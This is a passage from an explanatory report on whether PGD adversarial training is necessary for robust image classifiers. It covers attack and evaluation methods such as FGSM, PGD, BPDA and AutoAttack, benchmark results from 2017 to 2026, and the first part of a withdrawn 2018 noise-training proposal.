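# Is adversarial training with projected gradient descent necessary for robust image classifiers?

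## What is adversarial robustness, and how can it be measured?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give the right answer even when someone has deliberately altered its input to cause an error. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. The standard way to make such a network robust is adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD). At every step of training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the training images that make the current network fail, and the network then learns from the changed images. This search multiplies the computation needed for training, and since 2018 researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. Several have reported success, but many of their claims failed under better tests, so this report first explains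 how robustness is tested.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet correctly labelled as a panda and shifted each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

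Goodfellow and his co-authors also offered an explanation. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average size m. If an attacker shifts each input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum changes by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this change grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands of them.

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is meaningful only with a specified way to measure the size of a change. The two most common measures are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an attacker can alter every pixel as long as no single change exceeds ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Values of ε are not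 comparable across norms. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

Three datasets recur throughout this literature:

- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its usual ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.
- CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Its usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which many papers write as 0.031, or simply as 8 on the 0–255 scale. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5.
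- ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the standard task has a thousand classes. Its usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

The MNIST budget is much larger than the others, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read a digit after changes of that size. Budgets do have an upper limit, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which a classifier could label correctly only by luck.

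These budgets are conventions and don't describe real attackers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the small-norm setting highly limited, but defend it on the grounds that it is precise enough to test and that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attacker's knowledge

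Clean accuracy is measured on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy on test images altered by a specified attack with a specified budget. The gap between them can be large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ordinary network on MNIST to 99.2% clean accuracy. A simple attack with a budget of 0.3 reduced the network's accuracy to 6.4%.

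How far accuracy falls depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and any defence built around it. If the defence uses random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draws. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the network, and either works from its outputs or builds adversarial examples on a substitute network. Examples built on one network often fool another, which researchers call transferability. Researchers normally test defences against white-box attackers because algorithms tend not to stay secret, an assumption that security engineers have made since Kerckhoffs stated it for military ciphers in 1883.

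### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss would respond to a small increase in each pixel's value. The sign function keeps only whether each of these values is positive or negative, so the attack moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing the attacked image x′ takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

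FGSM assumes that the gradient at x still points the right way at a distance of ε. When the loss curves, that assumption fails. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, and α is the step size, usually well below ε. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted point. For ℓ∞ attacks, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The search normally starts at a random point inside the budget. ℓ2 attacks use the gradient itself, rescaled to unit length, instead of its sign.

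Measured robustness depends considerably on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train a CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% clean accuracy, then attacked it in several ways, each with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Black-box, 7-step PGD examples from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| Black-box, 7-step PGD examples from another PGD-trained copy | 64.2% |
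| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Someone who had run only the weakest of these attacks could have reported a network that was almost immune.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A network is robust on an image if it classifies the image correctly under every permitted change. An attack tests only a few of those changes. An error shows that the network isn't robust on that image, but an attack that finds no error may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

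Random testing cannot reliably measure adversarial robustness because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an adversary who searches deliberately may find one immediately.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label. For most networks, such proofs are infeasible or give very loose bounds. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested an exception, an MNIST network trained to make such proofs possible. At a budget of 0.3, the network's accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32%, and the strongest attack reduced it to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those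 figures. Nearly every other network in this literature has only an upper bound.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

FGSM and PGD use gradients to search for adversarial examples, so they can miss examples that exist if the network's gradients don't lead to them. This condition is called gradient masking.

PGD can fail because of numerical rounding. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the right label approaches 100%. If the network is confident enough, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy was still 79.67% under an improved PGD using cross-entropy, which suggests near-perfect robustness, but it fell to 40.22% under their full set of attacks. They also showed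 that dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, restored much of PGD's effectiveness.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. It identifies three causes. Some defences contain an operation that has no derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable ("shattered" gradients). Some randomise the input or the network, so each gradient reflects only one random sample. Others pass the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

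Several symptoms give masking away, because each contradicts something that must hold when an attack works properly:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. PGD can do everything FGSM can and then correct its course, so if FGSM wins, PGD has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker.
- Very large budgets do not bring full success. Once the attacker may paint the whole image grey, accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, a figure that discredits the attack behind it. Success that stays flat as the budget grows is suspicious for the same reason.
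- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points within the budget of an image. If one of them fools the network after PGD has failed, the gradients were misleading.

The defence k-winners-take-all is a clear example of the black-box symptom. It replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the network's output jump. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's tests, one gradient-based attack had no effect, and the best one reduced accuracy to 32.34%. A black-box attack that only tries random changes and keeps the useful ones reduced it to 20.44%.

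The absence of these symptoms is weaker evidence than their presence. Carlini and colleagues, who built a long checklist around such tests, warn that some completely ineffective defences probably pass every item on it.

### Getting around masked gradients: BPDA and expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues supplied the tools that later evaluations rely on. The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. Take a defence that first cleans the image with a function g and then classifies the result with a network f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). Suppose g rounds pixel values and therefore has no useful derivative. Since g is meant to leave the picture looking much the same, g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

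∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

The attacker runs the image forwards through the real defence, including the rounding, to compute the output. In the backward pass, the attacker skips g and applies the gradient of f directly to the pixels. If g changes its input too much for this to work, the attacker can instead backpropagate through any smooth function that resembles g. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps, though BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

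The stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues tried using it in both directions, which amounts to attacking a smoothed copy of the defence. They found the attack many times weaker against one defence (thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros) and ineffective against another. This is probably because the gradient is then computed for a different network, at activations the real one never produces. If a defence paper reports high robust accuracy after attacking only a smooth replica of its defence, that accuracy may reflect the mismatch between the replica and the original.

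Expectation over transformation deals with randomness. If the defence draws a random quantity r for each image, a single gradient tells the attacker how to beat a single draw. The remedy is to compute the gradient for n independent draws and follow the average:

∇ₓ E[f(x; r)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(x; rᵢ)

E is the average over the defence's randomness, and rᵢ is the i-th draw. The number of draws need not be large. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switched off neurons at random, had been tested by its designers with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step, and a repair for some numerical instability, to cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had described an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Under their own strongest attack, the defence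 still classified 32.8% of the originally correct images correctly, but averaging over random draws reduced that to zero.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Both examples come from a larger study by Athalye and colleagues. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the defences there that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, while staying within the budget that each defence's designers had chosen.

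| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2, normalised) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
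| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2, normalised) | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

Some of the defeated defences included adversarial training as an option. The figures in the table are for these defences without it.

Defense-GAN is the one defense that attacks only partly broke, but its 55% accuracy under attack overstates its robustness. The method replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, assuming that such images are safe. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, so the method would offer no protection if it made these replacements perfectly. The imprecision of the actual replacement step hindered the attack.

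The two defences without obfuscated gradients both train on adversarial examples. Cascade training, which prepares some of its examples in advance on a different network, kept little accuracy under attack, but its designers had tested it properly and had not claimed more. PGD training kept 47% accuracy, and over 70% at the smaller perturbation budget used for cascade training. Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. It was the only one of the nine methods with substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, which is why it became the standard against which researchers measure any substitute.

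The seven papers that failed were inadequately tested, even though their designers were competent and the work had passed peer review. The failures do not prove that the ideas behind those papers are worthless, and nine papers from one conference are a small sample.

### AutoAttack, and what a standard test cannot do

Building an attack by hand for every new defence takes weeks of expert work, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to be something anyone could run. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps, and when progress stalls, they halve the step size and restart from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between the output scores. Rescaling the scores does not change this second loss, so the confidence trick described above fails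 against it. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases and thirty in eight. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. For randomised defences, the "rand" version of AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step. It omits the attack that searches for the smallest successful change, because the resulting images are so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. This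 version also gave a lower accuracy than every reported figure it was compared with.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then built a public leaderboard of more than 120 models around AutoAttack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that at 8/255 AutoAttack changes images so heavily that even a simple detector can pick them out almost every time, and that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution grows. The point about realism is fair, but a white-box attacker can also study and target the detector, and AutoAttack is not designed to evade one. The detection method in the ICLR study had also looked good, until Athalye and colleagues gave it adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence and it passed 97% of them as harmless.

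The more serious limitation is that AutoAttack does not adapt. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from recent conferences, although nearly all had already faced attacks that their designers called adaptive. They needed no new techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without considering how their own differed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the work of adapting attacks to defences. A defence that scores well against AutoAttack therefore still needs testing with adaptive attacks, though a bad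 score is usually reason enough to stop examining it.

### Three senses of "necessary"

People who argue about whether PGD training is necessary for robustness often mean different things.

The question may be whether robust classifiers need to be trained on adversarial examples at all. A classifier trained only on natural images, or on noisy copies of them, would show that they don't if it kept good robust accuracy under adaptive attack.

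Someone may accept that training needs adversarial examples but doubt that these must come from multi-step PGD. This is largely a question of how much computation training needs. If training on examples from a one-step attack such as FGSM made classifiers just as robust, adversarial training could avoid most of its extra computation.

Or they may be asking whether any other method reaches the same robust accuracy. This is the strictest standard for a substitute, and the answer has to name a dataset, a norm and a budget. A method that uses no adversarial examples might reach 25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 where PGD training reaches 45%. It would provide real robustness but wouldn't match PGD training. The answer can also differ between datasets. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 all used variations on adversarial training, while the most robust network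 on MNIST was trained for provable guarantees.

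## How does PGD adversarial training work, and how far has it got?

PGD adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues changed the quantity to be lowered, so that each image counts at its worst:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of all changes δ within the perturbation budget, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. Researchers call the whole expression the min-max objective.

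The objective does not depend on any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is small, the loss stays small under every permitted change, including changes that only some future attack would find. But nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large deep network, and PGD only searches for it.

### One training step

A single step of the recipe goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
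2. Attack the changed images with k steps of PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Run the network on the final images with their original labels, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.

Once the network changes, the attacked images made to fool it are useless. With the usual budgets, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. They saw no benefit in using several random starts per batch, because each image gets a new start the next time it is used.

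An ordinary training step uses one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Each attack step also uses one of each. With k attack steps, each weight update therefore takes k + 1 pairs of passes, so seven-step training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

This rule of thumb is slightly too high. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a backward pass for training takes about as much compute as two forward passes, while one that needs only the pixel gradient takes about as much as one. An ordinary training step is then equivalent to three forward passes, and a training step with k attack steps is equivalent to 2k + 3. For k = 7 that is 17, or a little under six times the ordinary compute. Their training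 used ten attack steps and TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. They counted 27 forward passes per training step, nine times the ordinary compute. Researchers have looked for attacks that need less compute to use in training, with mixed results.

### An exact solution for linear classifiers

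The inner maximum has a formula when the classifier is linear. A linear classifier computes w·x + b and predicts one of two classes from the sign. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right, and a larger margin means a safer prediction.

A change δ shifts the margin by y·Σwᵢδᵢ. The worst change moves each pixel by the full ε according to the sign of its weight, so δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), as in the weighted sum that Goodfellow and his co-authors described. Each pixel then lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, and all the pixels together lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or the ℓ1 norm of w.

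For a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), an input with label +1 and margin 1.0, and ε = 0.1, the worst change is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). Changing the first pixel lowers the margin by 0.2, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.05, so the margin falls from 1.0 to 0.65. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3.5, so any ε above 1.0/3.5, or about 0.29, is enough to flip the prediction.

With this formula, adversarial training of a linear classifier requires no search. It is ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every image's margin. Larger weights reduce the margin more, so the classifier learns to ignore pixels that are only weakly related to the label. Losing the information in those pixels helps to explain why robust classifiers tend to lose some clean accuracy.

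Deep networks have no such formula. Most use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear only within small regions of image space. When the attack moves the image from one region into another, the signs of the gradient can change, and the formula no longer holds.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 3 of the recipe involves a shortcut. The worst δ depends on the weights, so it shifts whenever they do, but the weight update treats δ as fixed. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights, and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

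∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with both gradients taken with respect to θ

At the current weights, the worst-case loss has the same gradient as the loss at δ*, so a small enough gradient step that lowers the loss at δ* also lowers the worst-case loss.

Deep networks do not satisfy these conditions. ReLU units put kinks in the loss, though Mądry and colleagues reply that training practically never lands on one. The bigger problem is that PGD finds a change that locally maximises the loss but may not be the worst one in S. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues answer that PGD's change is the worst within some smaller set, and that the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that set. That is correct, but real attackers can use any change in S.

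Another difficulty arises when several changes to an image tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one of them should lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes this with a counterexample in which the step can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

A toy case with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose two changes to an image give losses of 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b. At a = b = 0, both losses are 1. A step against the gradient of the first loss lowers a by t and b by 2t. The first loss falls by 5t, but the second rises by 3t, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering a alone would have reduced both losses.

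### What 100,000 random starts can show

Mądry and colleagues also gathered experimental evidence by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points about as far apart as points chosen at random within the budget, but the losses at those points were tightly clustered, with no outliers. It therefore seemed to matter little which local maximum PGD found. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

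The conjecture has held up fairly well for Mądry and colleagues' own network, since AutoAttack later reduced its accuracy to only three points below the reported figure. But their experiment could not have proved the conjecture. As they acknowledge, PGD may miss the same isolated maximum from every starting point. The losses could also cluster because the network has masked gradients, which make every run get stuck in the same way.

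The clustering also makes the problem of ties harder to dismiss. Exact ties are presumably rare, but this experiment found many changes that were far apart and almost equally bad, and training against one may not help against the others. Starting PGD from a new random point on each pass probably helps, because it then finds different changes. In practice, the loss on attacked training images falls steadily, and the trained networks resist strong attacks. These results are the main evidence for the method, and the theorem partly explains them.

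### What the first robust networks learned

Mądry and colleagues found that networks need to be larger to be robust than to classify ordinary images accurately. On MNIST, very small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, widening the network tenfold raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

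Mądry and colleagues' best MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they tried, and it was small enough to inspect. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three compared single pixels with a threshold. Small changes to a pixel far below the threshold have no effect on such a filter. They then tried to build the thresholds and the network's other features in by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. This was only one attempt on one dataset, but it suggests that copying a robust network's visible features may not replace the training that produced them.

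### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can make a model less robust on test images, whereas longer training rarely does much harm in ordinary deep learning. They call this robust overfitting. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing.

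The decline was much worse on ImageNet, where robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to an average of 14.5% over the last five passes through the data. It also occurred with ℓ2 attacks and with TRADES. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but did not prevent it.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. None of the standard cures for overfitting that Rice and colleagues tried did better on its own, except that adding extra unlabeled images sometimes did. The results of that approach varied a great deal from one training pass to the next.

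Early stopping also explains why TRADES had seemed much better than plain PGD training. TRADES reported 56.6% robust accuracy using an early checkpoint, and plain PGD training reached 56.8% when it was stopped early too. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the newer algorithms of the time. They picked the best checkpoint using the test set, which slightly inflates the absolute accuracies, but the comparison with TRADES is fair because both methods benefited.

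Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the min-max objective itself, in which the trainer minimizes the same loss that the attacker maximizes. That loss is only a proxy for classification error, so an attack can raise it considerably by making the network less confident in a correct answer, without causing an error.

### From 44% to 74%

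The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. By early 2024, the best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had risen to 71%. Much of the progress came from larger networks and far more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers used generative models to make more, up to 50 million in some cases.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. All were WideResNets, the type of convolutional network that has dominated this benchmark. From the results they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources spent on it. One of their formulas is

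L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones. The formula gave accurate predictions for two synthetic datasets that were not used in the fitting.

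The laws suggested that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, trained on more images with about the same computation. This network reached 71.59%. Their largest run used 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct, and reached 73.71%.

That run needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which by their estimates is at least a fortieth of what it took to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama language model. The resulting classifier sorts thumbnail-sized pictures into ten classes and gets a quarter of them wrong under attack.

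### The predicted ceiling, and images that change class

Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The forecast extends far beyond their data, since 10³⁰ operations is hundreds of millions of times the computation used in their largest run. It also assumes that the training method and the family of networks stay the same. The forecast is therefore stronger evidence that scaling up the current method is a poor plan than that 90% is the true limit.

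They also looked for a reason why accuracy should have a ceiling. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, either before or after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of those images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had classified all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

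Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the class on their label. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants identified the labelled class, or if one did so with high confidence. Some of the invalid images had become ambiguous. In 39% of the 727, most participants made the same mistake as the network, and the picture often clearly showed the wrong class, which means the attack had changed the right answer.

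This weakens the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 does not change an image's class. However, the 727 invalid images account for only about 7 of the 26 percentage points that the network lost. Excluding them would raise its robust accuracy to only 79.49%. The study was also very small, and its participants knew its purpose. The share of invalid images might also differ for other networks, because attacks on more robust networks tend to produce changes that also mislead people.

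### The best results of 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench. The second-place entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have been a record, but an attack that used BPDA to get past the added operation reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's accuracy.

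Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher accuracy under AutoAttack, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They measured the accuracy themselves, and the network was not among RobustBench's top entries in April 2026, although its score would have put it first.

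| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | about 87% | 44.04% |
| Best on RobustBench in early 2024 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues trained with ten-step TRADES on a mixture of real and synthetic images for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as it usually does in this area of research, the network processed about 500 million images. At the speed they report, training would take almost two days on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

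They also measured the effect of the synthetic images. A smaller transformer trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images reached 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. It reached 73.77% when trained on a mixture that was 90% synthetic. Robust overfitting may explain some of that gap, since they always used the final weights instead of stopping early. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and the same number of images, their best network reached only 44.07% under AutoAttack.

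These leading networks all rely on multi-step adversarial training, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points in eight years. These figures are for ℓ∞ attacks only, and robustness to attacks in one norm carries over only partly to others.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of why even these networks fail. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images, recognisable or not, that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random pixel noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in the class passes 90%.

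They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. Their main measure is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th principal direction. For CIFAR-10 images, it ranges from 1, if all the variation lies along one line, to 3,072, if the variation is equal in every direction.

Real photographs of a single class score about 10. For an ordinary, non-robust network, the set scores about 3,060, and the samples look like noise. So the network confidently classifies a vast range of images as cats when no person would. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment. A set that spreads in nearly every direction also passes close to nearly every point, so a photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

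They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained. More robust networks had sets of lower dimension, which lay further from random images. For the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times the figure for real photographs. In a few classes where the dimension had dropped furthest, such as dogs and horses, some samples began to look like the animal. On this account, adversarial training has removed most of the excess dimensions, and the remaining ones still allow attacks.

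The evidence that dimension causes the failures is weaker. A correlation across 18 networks fits the hypothesis, but adversarial training might lower the dimension as a side effect of whatever makes a network robust. Salvatore and colleagues argue for a causal link using a simplified model in which each set is an ellipsoid. In this model, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3, so the model matches the direction of the effect but doesn't explain attacks that small.

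The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident on test images, while robust ones typically reach only 60% to 70% on those they classify correctly. The images that pass the threshold are therefore more unusual for a robust network, which could account for some of the fall in dimension. A more direct test would be to train a network specifically to shrink these sets and see whether it became robust, but none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

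## How was soft quantisation with noisy images meant to replace PGD adversarial training?

In 2018, PGD adversarial training was the only defence that kept substantial robustness on CIFAR-10 when Athalye and colleagues attacked it, and its main drawback was the amount of computation it required. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) argued in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* that it was not necessary. They put an extra layer in front of an ordinary network to push each pixel value towards one of a few levels, and they trained the network on natural images with random noise added, without computing any attacks. The proposal combined noise training, a gradient penalty and input processing, which other researchers have mostly tried separately. They posted the paper on 10 October 2018 and withdrew it nine days later.

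The three knew PGD-trained networks well. Two months earlier, in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018), they had presented a variant of PGD, designed to beat the original, that alters a whole batch of test images jointly instead of one at a time. It took first place on the leaderboard that Mądry's group ran for white-box attacks on its own networks. With 50 random restarts, it cut the accuracy of the group's MNIST network to 88.79%, only 0.7 percentage points below the 89.49% that PGD left.

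Zheng and colleagues objected to the amount of computation PGD training needs. On one graphics card, it took about two hours for MNIST and more than three days for CIFAR-10, and they estimated over 1,500 days for ImageNet. Ten-step PGD on the ImageNet test images had taken them about two hours, and they assumed that ImageNet training would need at least 100 times the roughly 9 million attacked images that Mądry's group had used for its CIFAR-10 network. If their test set was the usual 50,000 images, those numbers do give about 1,500 days. But 900 million attacked images would mean about 700 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, far more than usual. A hundred passes would still have taken about seven months.

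### Rounding the pixels of MNIST

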